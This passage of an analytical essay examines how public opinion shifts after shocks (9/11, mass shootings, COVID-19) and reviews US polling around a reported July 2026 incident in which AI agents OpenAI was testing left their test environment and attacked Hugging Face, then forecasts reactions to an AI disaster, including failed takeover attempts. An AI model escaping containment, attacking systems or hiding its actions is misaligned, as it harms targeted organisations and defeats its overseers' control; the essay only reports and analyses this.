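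They had some good evidence that this had not happened. After the same adjustments, people near shootings were no more liberal on abortion, climate change, same-sex marriage or immigration. The link was also stronger for shootings with more victims. But *Learning about Spatial and Temporal Proximity using Tree-Based Methods (2024)* made similar assumptions about distance with survey data from 2016, and found lower support for gun control near shootings. Being near a shooting could have raised support in 2010 and lowered it in 2016, but it seems more likely that the method is fragile.

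A panel study avoids much of this problem, and Newman and Hartman also used one. It interviewed the same people in 2010 and 2012, and those who had a shooting nearby between the interviews became about 6 points more likely to want stricter gun laws. Earlier opinion mattered much more. People who had wanted stricter laws in 2010 were nearly 80 points more likely to want them in 2012 than people who had wanted looser ones.

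David Barney and Brian Schaffner then reanalysed the panel and reached a different conclusion. They found that after a shooting, Democrats became more supportive of gun control and Republicans less supportive, so overall support did not change, according to Tufts Now's *Why Mass Shootings Don't Lead to Gun Control* (2019).

### Why the same data gave different answers

Much of the disagreement was about who had been "exposed" to a shooting. For example, a woman might live 10 miles from a 2007 shooting and 30 miles from a 2011 one. Newman and Hartman at first would have counted her as unexposed between 2010 and 2012, because the nearest shooting had happened before then. Barney and Schaffner would have counted her as exposed, because a new shooting had happened within range. They also found that the original analysis had mistakenly included some shootings that happened after people were interviewed.

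In a reply, *Accounting for Pre-Treatment Exposure in Panel Data (2019)*, Newman and Hartman argued that neither approach was right. Perhaps the woman had already changed her mind in 2007, so a second shooting would have little further effect. Of the 2,592 people whom Barney and Schaffner's approach counted as exposed, 64 percent had lived within 100 miles of another shooting since 2005. When Newman and Hartman removed these people, exposure again had an effect, raising the odds of a more pro-control answer by 27 percent in one model and 41 percent in another.

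For someone with a 42 percent chance of wanting stricter laws, odds that are 27 percent higher mean a chance of about 48 percent:

$$\frac{0.42}{0.58} \times 1.27 \approx 0.92, \qquad \frac{0.92}{1 + 0.92} \approx 0.48$$

That is again a rise of about 6 points, but the evidence for it is weak. The smaller estimate would not pass the usual test of statistical significance. When everyone exposed in the previous ten years was excluded from the same model, which should have given an even cleaner comparison, the increase in the odds shrank to 5 percent and could easily have been chance.

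The three possible answers created another difficulty. A researcher can measure either the share of people who say "more strict" or the share who say "less strict". *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (Yamauchi 2020) shows that this choice matters. To compare change between two groups, a researcher has to assume that their opinions would have moved in parallel if there had been no shooting. Before 2012, the share saying "more strict" did move in parallel among people who would later live near a shooting and other people, but the share saying "less strict" did not.

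Yamauchi therefore developed a method that uses all three answers together. With the two-interview panel, he found an effect only among Democrats who had a shooting nearby for the first time in a decade. He found no clear change among Republicans in either direction. These results support neither the general rise that Newman and Hartman reported nor the movement in opposite directions that Barney and Schaffner reported. With three interviews, which allowed a better check of the assumption about parallel movement, he found little evidence of any effect.

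All of these panels left about two years between interviews, so a person could have changed their mind after a shooting and changed it back before the next interview. *The Effect of Real-World Events on Political Attitudes and Preference Intensity* (Baxter-King, 2024) avoids this problem by using a survey of about 6,300 people a week, nearly 500,000 in all, from July 2019 to January 2021. That period included ten mass shootings.

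Before the shootings, people within 10 miles of the sites favoured gun control more than people over 100 miles away, so a single survey taken afterwards could have made it look as if the shootings had raised support. When Baxter-King compared people from the same postal areas in the 20 weeks before and after six of the shootings, support for gun control fell by 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. The data rule out a rise of more than about 0.9 points. Neither Democrats nor Republicans near the shootings changed their views noticeably, and national support did not change in the days after a shooting.

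This study deserves the most weight because it is much larger than the others and its interviews took place soon after each event. It doesn't follow individuals, though, so it would miss equal numbers of people in the same party moving in opposite directions. By the period it covers, Americans had also heard about mass shootings for decades, and most had settled views on guns. Earlier shootings did seem to move national opinion briefly. Support for gun control jumped after the school shootings at Columbine in 1999 and Newtown in 2012, then quickly returned to its earlier trend.

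Two mass shootings in August 2019 did change how much people cared about gun policy. On 3 and 4 August, gunmen in El Paso, Texas, and Dayton, Ohio, killed or injured more than 80 people. Baxter-King used an experiment in which people chose between two invented sets of policies, which shows how much weight they give to each issue. After the two shootings, people became about 4 points more likely to choose the set that contained a gun policy they favoured. Both Democrats and Republicans gave gun policy more weight, although neither party's opinion of the policies themselves had changed. A shooting in Odessa, Texas, four weeks later had no such effect.

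### COVID-19 and party loyalty

When COVID-19 arrived, Americans had no established party positions on social distancing or closing schools to stop a virus, but such positions soon formed. *Partisanship, Health Behavior, and Policy Attitudes in the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021) reports a survey of 3,000 American adults conducted between 20 and 23 March 2020, about a week after President Trump declared a national emergency. The survey covered dozens of health behaviours, worries and policy preferences.

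During the pandemic, Democrats were more worried than Republicans and more likely to have changed their behaviour. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for age, income and other personal characteristics. Differences in news consumption, local rules and local deaths didn't consistently explain it either. Party predicted people's responses more consistently than anything else in the survey.

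To describe this pattern, the model needs another term:

$$\text{after}_i = s + c \times \text{before}_i + g \times \text{party}_i + u_i$$

If the party term is +½ for a Democrat and −½ for a Republican, $g$ is the gap that opens between a Democrat and a Republican who had the same attitude beforehand. If $g$ is 20 points, the Democrat ends up 10 points above where they would otherwise be and the Republican 10 points below. If the parties are the same size, this doesn't change the national average.

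A single survey taken during a crisis can't separate $g$ from $c$. Democrats might have responded to what politicians and commentators were telling them, or they might already have been more trusting of scientists and more willing to accept government rules. A panel that had measured those attitudes before 2020 would help distinguish between these explanations.

The policy preferences in the March survey fit either explanation. Republicans were less worried about the virus, but more likely than Democrats to support restrictions on trade and cross-border movement. If they had simply thought the virus was harmless, they should have been less supportive of every measure. Many Republicans already favoured tighter borders, so earlier attitudes may have shaped which precautions appealed to them. But Trump had restricted travel from China at the end of January while playing down the danger at home,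 so Republicans who followed his lead would have held the same combination of views.

Canada is a useful comparison because its politicians mostly agreed at first. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues, 2020) examined social media posts by Canadian politicians, Google searches and a survey of the public from the early weeks of the pandemic. It found no member of parliament from any party who played down the virus. People in places that voted more heavily for the Conservative Party searched no less for information about it, and people on the left and right took similar precautions.

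Canadian Conservatives were no more relaxed about COVID-19 than their opponents, which suggests that conservative attitudes alone didn't make people relaxed and that cues from political elites played a part. The comparison isn't perfect, because Canadian Conservatives are less right-wing than American Republicans, and party loyalty is a weaker part of many Canadians' identity.

The most likely explanation combines the two. Cues seem to have determined which American party became more worried, while loyalties formed long before 2020 determined which cues people listened to. A pollster in 2019 could have better predicted how Americans would behave in the pandemic by asking which party they supported than by asking whether they were afraid of viruses.

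### What separates the patterns

The events differed in several ways that could explain why people came together, split or stayed where they were.

| Event | Outside enemy blamed | Parties already divided on the issue | Leaders agreed | Duration of the threat | Main pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 September attacks | Yes | Not sharply | Yes, at first | Years | Convergence |
| US mass shootings | Rarely | Yes | No | Brief but repeated | Little change, perhaps some polarisation |
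| COVID-19 in the United States | By some | Not on this threat | No | Years | Sorting by party |
| COVID-19 in Canada, early 2020 | Not mainly | Not on this threat | Yes | Early weeks only | Little party difference |

With so few events and so many differences, the table can't show how much each condition matters. Some comparisons are more informative than others.

**Agreement among leaders** has the best evidence behind it. The United States and Canada faced the same virus at the same time, but people split by party only in the United States, where politicians did too. The contrast between the American response to 11 September and the British response to the Manchester bombing is consistent with this. However, leaders may agree partly because their voters already do.

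**An outside enemy** gives people someone to oppose together. *Threat Anxiety and Support of Anti Terrorism Policies* (Huddy, Feldman and colleagues, 2005) cites earlier research in which Americans supported military action abroad in proportion to the threat a foreign aggressor posed to US interests. The 2016 attack on a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, was both a mass shooting and an act of terrorism by a gunman who had declared loyalty to Islamic State. Baxter-King describes a study by Zhang and Liu (2024) that found support for spending on counterterrorism rose after the attack, while views on gun control did not change. The attack seems to have changed people's views on the foreign enemy but not on the domestic argument over guns.

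Having an enemy to blame isn't enough to unite people, though. Trump and many of his supporters blamed China for COVID-19, but Americans still divided over masks, closures and how serious the disease was.

**Existing disagreement** makes opinion harder to move. By 2019, Americans had heard both parties' arguments about gun control after many mass shootings. On a new issue, people have fewer arguments ready and need someone to tell them what an event means, so leaders have more influence in either direction. This is why COVID-19 could divide people so quickly even though they had never disagreed about it before.

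**A lasting threat** can sustain a change in attitudes, since people who still feel in danger have a reason to keep the views they formed out of fear. Hetherington and Suhay's surveys come from the years after 11 September, not just the following weeks. News coverage of a single shooting, by contrast, fades. But a long crisis also gives politicians more to disagree about, such as who should pay, what should close and who was at fault. The Canadian evidence covers only the first weeks, so it can't show how long unity lasts.

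AI is closer to COVID-19 than to guns in how much people already disagree about it. The parties differ in how alarmed they are but want many of the same safeguards, and half of Americans agree with neither party's approach. The long series of earlier shootings may also have dulled the effect of each new one, and an AI disaster would have no such history. Both differences suggest that an AI disaster could change opinion more than shootings change opinion on gun control, and that today's small gap between the parties is a poor predictor of the gap afterwards.

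It is less clear whether an AI disaster would provide an outside enemy. An AI that tried to seize control might look like one, and so might a foreign government that used AI in an attack. But if an American company had built the system and American officials had allowed its release, people could blame the company or the officials.

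## Opinion before and after the AI incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Nobody died, so the attack was not an AI disaster. But pollsters had asked Americans about AI in the months before it and repeated a few questions word for word afterwards. The answers hardly changed, perhaps because many people hadn't heard of the attack.

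The news came out in stages, with disclosures on 16 and 21 July and more reports on 26 August. In September, people inside the industry issued a series of public warnings. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, called for slower development. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax".

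### How to measure the effect of a sudden event

The best way to measure how an event changed opinion is to find a survey that was already under way when it happened. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2020) explain the method in *Unexpected Event during Survey Design*. Since nobody scheduled the interviews around the event, whether someone answered the day before or the day after is largely a matter of luck. The people who answered before can therefore serve as a comparison group, and the difference between the two groups' average answers estimates the event's effect. The study of the Manchester Arena bombing used this method.

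The method assumes that the people interviewed before and after the event are alike. That assumption can fail even in a well-run survey, because keen respondents tend to answer at once and busy ones after a reminder. The later group may therefore have held different opinions all along. Researchers can check for this by comparing the groups on things the event couldn't have changed, such as age or past votes.

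It also assumes that nothing else changed opinion between the interviews. Other news may break in the same week, or opinion may already be drifting. Researchers can check for drift by picking an earlier date on which nothing happened and seeing whether opinion changed then too. If it did, the apparent effect of the real event may be part of the same drift.

Both assumptions are easier to defend when the interviews are only days apart. But a short window contains few interviews, so the method works best with very large surveys.

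The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey was under way on the day of the first disclosure, but it is too small for this purpose. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 652 people between 16 and 28 June and another 668 between 7 and 19 July. If the July interviews were spread evenly over the 13 days, about 205 people answered on or after 16 July, and about 1,115 answered earlier. Allowing for weighting, the margins of error are about 8.8 points for the later group and 3.8 for the earlier one:

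$$\sqrt{8.8^2 + 3.8^2} \approx 9.6$$

This comparison could detect a change in opinion only if it reached almost 10 points within four days. The survey also ended two days before the second disclosure, so everyone answered before the full news was out. Its 1,241 repeat interviews with people from the spring survey therefore measure how much opinion was changing before the attack became widely known.

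### Questions repeated in the same words

Without a large survey that spans the disclosures, the alternative is to compare separate polls taken weeks or months apart. This is much weaker evidence, because other events in between could also have changed opinion. The table shows the pairs of polls that used the same wording, along with the Annenberg results for comparison.

| Question and pollster | Earlier (%) | Later (%) | Change (points) | Margin of the change (points) | Main news in between |
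| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55 (March) | 53 (September) | −2 | about 4 | The attack and the warnings |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36 (August) | 39 (September) | +3 | about 4.2 | The warnings |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 41.9 (February–March) | 39.5 (June–July) | −2.4 | 4.8 | Almost none of it |
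| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65.4 (February–March) | 67.9 (June–July) | +2.5 | 4.7 | Almost none of it |

The Quinnipiac margin assumes each poll had about 1,200 respondents, and weighting would make it somewhat wider. The Reuters/Ipsos margin assumes the August poll had the same 3-point margin as the September poll.

None of the four changes is larger than its margin of error. The two that span the attack or the warnings are about the same size as the other two, so there is no sign that opinion moved faster after July than before.

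Of the four questions, only Quinnipiac's was asked both before the attack and after the warnings. The share expecting more good than harm was 34 percent both times, and the share without an opinion rose from 11 to 13 percent. The share expecting more harm than good was 44 percent in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Comparing September with that figure would show a 9-point rise, but all of that rise had happened by March, four months before the attack.

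The Reuters/Ipsos figure of 39 percent was the highest since the pollsters began asking in March, but a high in so short a series is weak evidence that opinion changed. If they asked every month, September's reading was the seventh, and it would be the highest about one time in seven even if opinion never changed. The 3-point increase since August may still be real, because a poll of 1,277 people can easily miss a change of that size. Since the comparison starts in August, it is better evidence of the reaction to the warnings than of the reaction to the July disclosures.

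Reuters reports that 11 percent of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll called AI's impact positive, while half were unsure or did not answer. Nearly everyone gave an opinion in response to Quinnipiac's question, but it asked about the future and offered only good and harm as choices. Many Americans may therefore be undecided about what AI is doing to society, even if they will pick a side when pressed. Their answers could change quickly after an event that affected them.

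The issue didn't become much more salient either. In September, still no more than 1 percent of respondents named technology when Gallup asked its monthly question about the country's most important problem.

The surveys with the best baselines don't yet have results from after the incidents. Pew Research Center (2026) finished interviewing for its main trend question on 28 June, 18 days before the first disclosure. Pew has been asking that question about once a year. If it keeps to that schedule, the next result will come in mid-2027, when it will be hard to separate the effect of the attack from that of a year of other news.

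### Polls that look comparable but aren't

YouGov polled on the pace of AI development in May and again a few days after the second disclosure, so its timing was much better than Quinnipiac's. Taken at face value, the results suggest that Americans became less alarmed. In the poll of 9 to 11 May, 71 percent thought AI development was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026). In the poll of 25 to 27 July, 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). The margin of error for the difference is 4.8 points, so the 8-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

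The difference between the May and July results almost certainly comes from the answers people could give. The May figures add up to 100 percent, while the July figures add up to 89, which suggests that only the July poll reported people who were unsure. Leaving those people out makes the two sets of results identical after rounding.

| View of the pace of AI | May (%) | July, as published (%) | July, leaving out the other 11 percent (%) |
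| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too fast | 71 | 63 | 71 |
| About right | 27 | 24 | 27 |
| Too slow | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An exact match is partly luck, since nobody knows how the missing 11 percent would have answered if they had been made to choose. The "too fast" share could have been anywhere from 63 percent, if all of them had said the pace was about right, to 74 percent, if all of them had said "too fast". Even 74 percent would be only 3 points higher than in May, which is within the margin of error. These polls can't show that opinion was stable, but they make a large jump in alarm in the week after the disclosure unlikely.

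In the same July poll, only 11 percent of respondents said they trusted AI to make ethical decisions, while in a YouGov survey from the spring 23 percent trusted it at least a fair amount to do so. This doesn't necessarily mean that trust halved after the attack, because the two polls offered different answer choices. Someone who has "a fair amount" of trust might reasonably answer "no" when the choice is simply whether they trust AI or not.

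The other September polls show opinion at the time but not whether it had changed, because they have no comparable poll from before July. Ortutay and Sanders report AP-NORC's finding that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast. This is close to YouGov's July figure, but the two organisations draw their samples differently. CBS News focused on government policy and jobs in May, while its main September result was about AI models harming people.

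YouGov described American concerns as "rising quickly" after a poll of 18 to 21 September. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after a week of warnings. These reports are probably some evidence of a rise, because YouGov regularly repeats its own questions. But both followed the warnings, so they can't show that people had reacted to the attack in July.

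### How many people had heard of the attack

The best available evidence suggests that many Americans hadn't heard of the attack by late August. This evidence comes from focus groups that the consultancy Engagious held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most participants had not heard of the attack before their session and that many were horrified when they learned of it.

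In the July sessions, the consultancy Engagious tried to persuade people that AI could be catastrophic by citing warnings from Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced them with an account of the attack, and it reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants compared the attack to films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

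This is weak evidence of how persuasive the attack was. The consultancy was looking for effective messages in favour of AI safety rules, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, dropping an argument that AI makes people dumber, adding one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction. Focus groups are also small, and people may react more strongly in front of a moderator than to a headline at home.

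The finding that few participants had heard of the attack is more believable, because it doesn't depend on the script and the consultancy had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. But participants in a few focus groups are not a random sample of Americans, so the finding can't show what percentage of Americans had heard of the attack.

Far more people seem to have noticed the September warnings. Sixty-nine percent told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Some were probably exaggerating, since people like to seem well informed, and others may have learned about the attack from the same coverage.

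Low awareness limits what a flat poll result can prove. If people who hadn't heard of the attack didn't change their minds, then

$$\text{national shift} = \text{share who heard} \times \text{average change among those who heard}$$

Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans expecting more harm fell by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 4, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 2. If 20 percent of Americans knew about the attack by late September, a national rise of 2 points would mean a rise of 10 points among those who knew, which would be a strong reaction. If 80 percent knew, the rise among them could be no more than 2.5 points.

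So the polls can't show whether most people heard about the attack and weren't concerned, or whether a few were alarmed and most never heard about it. The focus groups make the second explanation more likely, at least until September. The difference matters for predicting the reaction to an AI disaster, which almost everyone would hear about within a day. People who knew about this attack and weren't concerned might be hard to alarm, but if most people never heard about it, the polls don't show how they would react to an event they did hear about.

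Pollsters could have settled much of this in early August with one question, by asking a random sample of people how much they had heard about an AI system attacking another company before asking them anything else about AI. They could then have compared people who had heard about it with people who hadn't, although people who follow the news differ in other ways too.

### What else was in the news

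The warnings are the largest complication. If worry did rise in September, they are a more likely cause than the attack, which had been public for two months. But the attack may have helped prompt the warnings or led the press to take them more seriously. In that case, an estimate that excludes their influence would understate the attack's full effect. A forecast for an AI disaster needs that full effect, because leaders would comment on a disaster too.

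About half of the 2,064 adults polled by the research firm Public First between 13 and 15 September thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, while 26 percent thought it was marketing, according to The Express Tribune. In the same poll, 58 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 44 percent of Trump's said they would pause AI development. Trump was dismissing the warnings at the time, so they may have alarmed Democrats while leaving many Republicans unmoved.

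YouGov found that worry about AI ending humanity has risen since 2023 among liberals, but found no such rise among conservatives. This fits that possibility, but most of the rise could have happened long before the summer.

The change in opinion between March and September would include anyone who became more pessimistic about AI because of AI-related job cuts. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from June in which 53 percent worried that AI would put someone in their household out of work. Large companies had recently announced such cuts, including the software firm Intuit, which was laying off 17 percent of its staff.

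Candidates were also talking about data centres and jobs ahead of the 3 November election, and local disputes over data centres gave people a reason to dislike AI that had nothing to do with rogue agents. In the Annenberg panel, opposition to local data centres rose by about 12 points between the spring and summer interviews, before the full news of the Hugging Face attack. If the interviews had taken place in June and August instead, the same rise might have looked like a reaction to the attack.

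Job cuts, warnings and disputes over data centres would all tend to make people more negative about AI, so a large rise in worry would have been hard to attribute to the attack. The lack of a rise in Quinnipiac's figures is more informative, because all of these pressures together didn't push the share expecting harm above its March level. An opposing influence could have hidden their effect, though, for example if Trump reassured Republicans while Democrats grew more worried.

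### An attack without victims

The repeated questions may also have been on the wrong topic to detect a change in opinion. Quinnipiac asked people about AI in their own daily lives, and an attack on a company that most of them had never dealt with gave them little reason to change that view. The attack could have made them more afraid of hacking by AI without changing their answer.

When ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans in October about specific dangers, hacking came out ahead of every other risk reported.

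| Possible result of the growth of AI | Say the risk is high (%) |
| --- | --- |
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73 |
| Many jobs disappear | 65 |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62 |
| Economic inequality increases | 54 |
| Human extinction | 33 |

Majorities in every age group and party rated the risk of hacking as high. The attack may have contributed to that, but people have worried about hackers for decades, and a single poll can't show whether fewer people rated the risk as high in June. The question about hacking is still a better baseline for a future cyberattack by an AI than a general question about harm.

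The public would probably react quite differently to an AI incident that killed people. The harm from Chernobyl and Deepwater Horizon was visible and stayed in the news for weeks, while most people saw no damage from the attack on Hugging Face and had no victims to identify with. The attack's weak effect on national opinion is therefore a reasonable guide to the next incident that harms only a technology company, but a poor guide to how far opinion would shift after a disaster.

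Quinnipiac's polls also can't measure how closely people keep to their earlier views, because each poll interviews a separate sample. The 1,241 people in the Annenberg panel have already answered the same questions twice, so a third interview would show whether they kept to their earlier views as closely after the attack and the warnings as they had before.

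## Which attitudes would harden after an AI disaster

If an AI disaster killed many people in the United States, Americans would probably start to care much more about AI, which ranked last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). Support for stopping AI development would probably rise too. Most Americans already want safety rules and distrust the leaders of AI companies, so a disaster would mainly make them feel more strongly about both.

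These are judgements rather than measurements, and they depend on how much each attitude could still shift, how firmly people hold it, how well it fits the event, and what politicians and other prominent people would probably say. They assume a disaster that everyone agrees an AI caused, such as a deadly power cut.

### Demand for safety rules

Support for independent safety standards was already 86 percent in the September Quinnipiac University Poll, so it can't grow much. The strength of that support could grow a little more, since 74 percent called guardrails "very important".

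The belief that the government has done too little has more room to grow, mostly among Republicans. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 31 percent of Republicans thought the amount of regulation was about right, compared with 12 percent of Democrats. Among heavy users of AI, 63 percent said there was too little regulation, so using AI a lot doesn't seem to make people content with the rules.

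People hold this general view more firmly than their views on any particular rule. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, support ranged from 78 percent for mandatory standards to 59 percent for national-security testing. After a disaster, support would probably grow most for whatever measure people thought could have prevented it. An AI attack on the power grid, for example, could greatly increase support for national-security testing but barely change support for "safety standards".

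Politicians would probably argue about whether AI rules should be compulsory rather than whether to have any. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the Texas Democrat Greg Casar called for mandatory independent testing after the attack on Hugging Face. The Trump administration came into office opposed to AI regulation but had become more assertive by then. In June, Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government test their models 30 days before release, though it ruled out mandatory licensing. Later that week, the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and lifted them only after the company strengthened its safeguards.

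### Support for stopping development

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 percent chose "stop" and 47 percent chose "slow down". Suppose that after a disaster a fraction $m$ of the people who wanted to slow down decide that companies should stop, and nobody else changes their mind:

$$\text{stop share afterwards} = 30 + 47m$$

| Part of the "slow down" group that switches | "Stop" afterwards (%) | "Slow down" afterwards (%) | Total (%) |
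| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.0 | 47.0 | 77 |
| 10 percent | 34.7 | 42.3 | 77 |
| 30 percent | 44.1 | 32.9 | 77 |
| 50 percent | 53.5 | 23.5 | 77 |

This is arithmetic on assumptions, not a forecast. "Stop" would overtake "slow down" if about 18 percent of the people who chose "slow down" switched to "stop", and it would become the majority view if about 43 percent did. A headline that combined the two answers would show 77 percent however many switched.

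Past accidents don't narrow the range much. After Chernobyl, opposition to nuclear power rose by 6 percentage points in the United States and by 22 in Britain. The "stop" share would match the American rise if 13 percent of the "slow down" group switched to it, and the British rise if 47 percent did.

A deadly AI failure at home would probably change Americans' opinions more than a distant reactor accident did. It seems reasonable to guess that the share answering "stop" would rise by 10 to 20 points in the first weeks, making it the most common answer but probably not a clear majority. If opinion then followed the pattern in Western countries after Chernobyl, a little under half of that rise would remain a year later.

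Support for a halt is also weakly held, and fewer people would switch to supporting one if the government quickly introduced safety standards they found convincing.

The AI industry would send mixed signals. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused training after the attack and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". But Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that a week after OpenAI disclosed its role, Altman was in Washington pushing for the quick release of its latest model.

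Such statements make a slowdown sound less extreme, and a disaster would probably prompt more of them. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised to support much stronger regulation if there is clearer evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

### Distrust of company leaders

Here too, the change would mostly be in how strongly people feel. In September, 45 percent of Americans had no trust at all in AI company leaders, and that share would probably pass 50 percent after a deadly AI failure.

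Distrust would rise further if the company had been careless. OpenAI failed to notice its agent's attack for days, according to people familiar with the investigation whose account Axios repeats. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, told Kahn and Forlini that it would be a "total loss of trust moment" if OpenAI's own controls turned out to have failed. Many Americans can't tell the AI companies apart, so they would probably distrust the whole industry.

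Politicians of both parties would have good reason to condemn an unpopular company. The company might try to blame its model instead. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel criticized the phrase "going rogue" for letting companies do this and avoid admitting they had "messed up".

Stronger distrust could also make people less afraid of AI itself, because they might not believe a company that said its AI had acted alone. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes social media users who dismissed the Hugging Face attack as a marketing stunt to make OpenAI's models look powerful.

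### Fear of autonomous AI and fear of misuse

In the Quinnipiac poll, Americans worried more about people misusing AI than about autonomous AI agents, by 52 to 33 percent. If 10 in every 100 Americans switched their answer from misuse to agents, the order would reverse. Many people fear both and probably have no firm view on which is worse, so a deadly loss of control of an AI agent could easily cause a switch of that size. A terrorist attack using AI would probably widen the gap. Both fears could also rise at once, so pollsters should ask about each separately.

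Some people would blame humans even for a clear loss of control. Platformer quotes a social media user who argued after the Hugging Face attack that "the only intent comes from the prompt". Someone who thinks this way could become much more worried about AI and still tell a pollster that people are the greater danger.

Pollsters could learn more by asking about blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), British and American participants read a fictional story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of a bank account. They then judged separately how much each had caused the loss, how much each was to blame and whether each could have foreseen it. The same questions would work after a real disaster.

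### The gap between the parties

The partisan gap in alarm might narrow, because more Republicans than Democrats are not yet alarmed. But within days, the parties could divide over who was to blame. They would probably continue to agree on specific safeguards.

This is the least certain of the five forecasts because it depends heavily on what leaders say. Republicans have already heard arguments for dismissing AI risk. Kahn and Forlini quote David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accusing Anthropic of "fearmongering" to get regulation that suited it. But they also report that the head of the National Security Agency and the director of the CIA had expressed grave concern about the latest models' hacking abilities. Republicans who ignore warnings from AI companies might listen to security officials, particularly after a cyberattack.

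### How the forecast depends on the disaster

The table gives the most likely change for three kinds of event.

| Attitude | Attack by people using AI | Deadly loss of control | Failed takeover, facts disputed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand for safety rules | Stronger, mainly for limits on who can use AI | Stronger, mainly for testing and off switches | Little change on average |
| Support for stopping | Small rise | Large rise | Small rise |
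| Distrust of company leaders | Somewhat stronger | Much stronger | Stronger, with doubts about the company's account |
| Fear that grows most | Misuse | Autonomous AI | Autonomous AI, among those who believe the account |
| Party gap | Narrower if a foreign enemy is to blame | Depends on leaders | Wider |

**An attack by people using AI** might not count as an AI disaster to the public. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives the example of a pandemic that someone started with AI's help. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. The AI company's records could show whether AI was used, but the company may have deleted them or may prefer to hide them.

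People might want more AI even if everyone knew that the attackers had used it. According to the same post, a cyberattack would probably increase demand for AI defences, and if a foreign rival was responsible, people would probably direct most of their anger at the attacker. That would resemble the American reaction to 11 September.

The disruption would also have to affect people directly. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did no physical damage, but it caused petrol queues and panic buying and made a much greater impression.

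**A deadly loss of control** would raise support for stopping AI development the most, because there would be no human attacker to blame and better defences against criminals would not solve the problem.

**A failed takeover attempt** would probably confuse the public at first. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients in different hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a patient's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. An AI's attempt to seize control could be just as confusing, especially if the AI had tried to hide what it was doing.

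If the attempt did little damage, people might also see it as harmless. A commenter on *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* argues that few AI systems would be capable enough to frighten people but not to succeed. A failed attempt might therefore look clumsy. As with nuclear near misses, people on each side would probably take it as proof that they were right.

### Would people heed a warning shot?

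Writers on AI risk have argued for years about whether a limited disaster, which they call a "warning shot", would alert the world to a greater danger.

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* predicts strict limits on AI research after a disaster. Its main example is Three Mile Island. The accident led to no confirmed deaths, but according to the post, it allowed activists to get nuclear power regulated so heavily that new American plants made no financial sense. COVID-19 had no such effect on laboratories, and the post argues that this was because people saw it as a natural event. It expects the reaction to an AI disaster to be more like the one to 11 September, because people could blame a company.

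The Three Mile Island accident reinforced a trend that was already under way. According to a history by AI Impacts, a research project, the US founded its Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, and companies had cancelled many planned plants before the accident. Three Mile Island is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that an accident can start such a trend. It may still be a good precedent for AI, because most Americans already want stricter rules.

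Soares expects much less. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, he points out that even COVID-19, which killed millions, didn't lead to a global ban on "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Few scientists do this work, so a ban would have disrupted little, whereas enormous commercial interests would oppose limits on AI. A commenter replied that governments had acted forcefully on other threats, including terrorism after 11 September, the Y2K computer bug and asteroids. COVID-19 is also a poor test of how people react to a disaster with a known culprit, because nobody has shown that a laboratory caused it.

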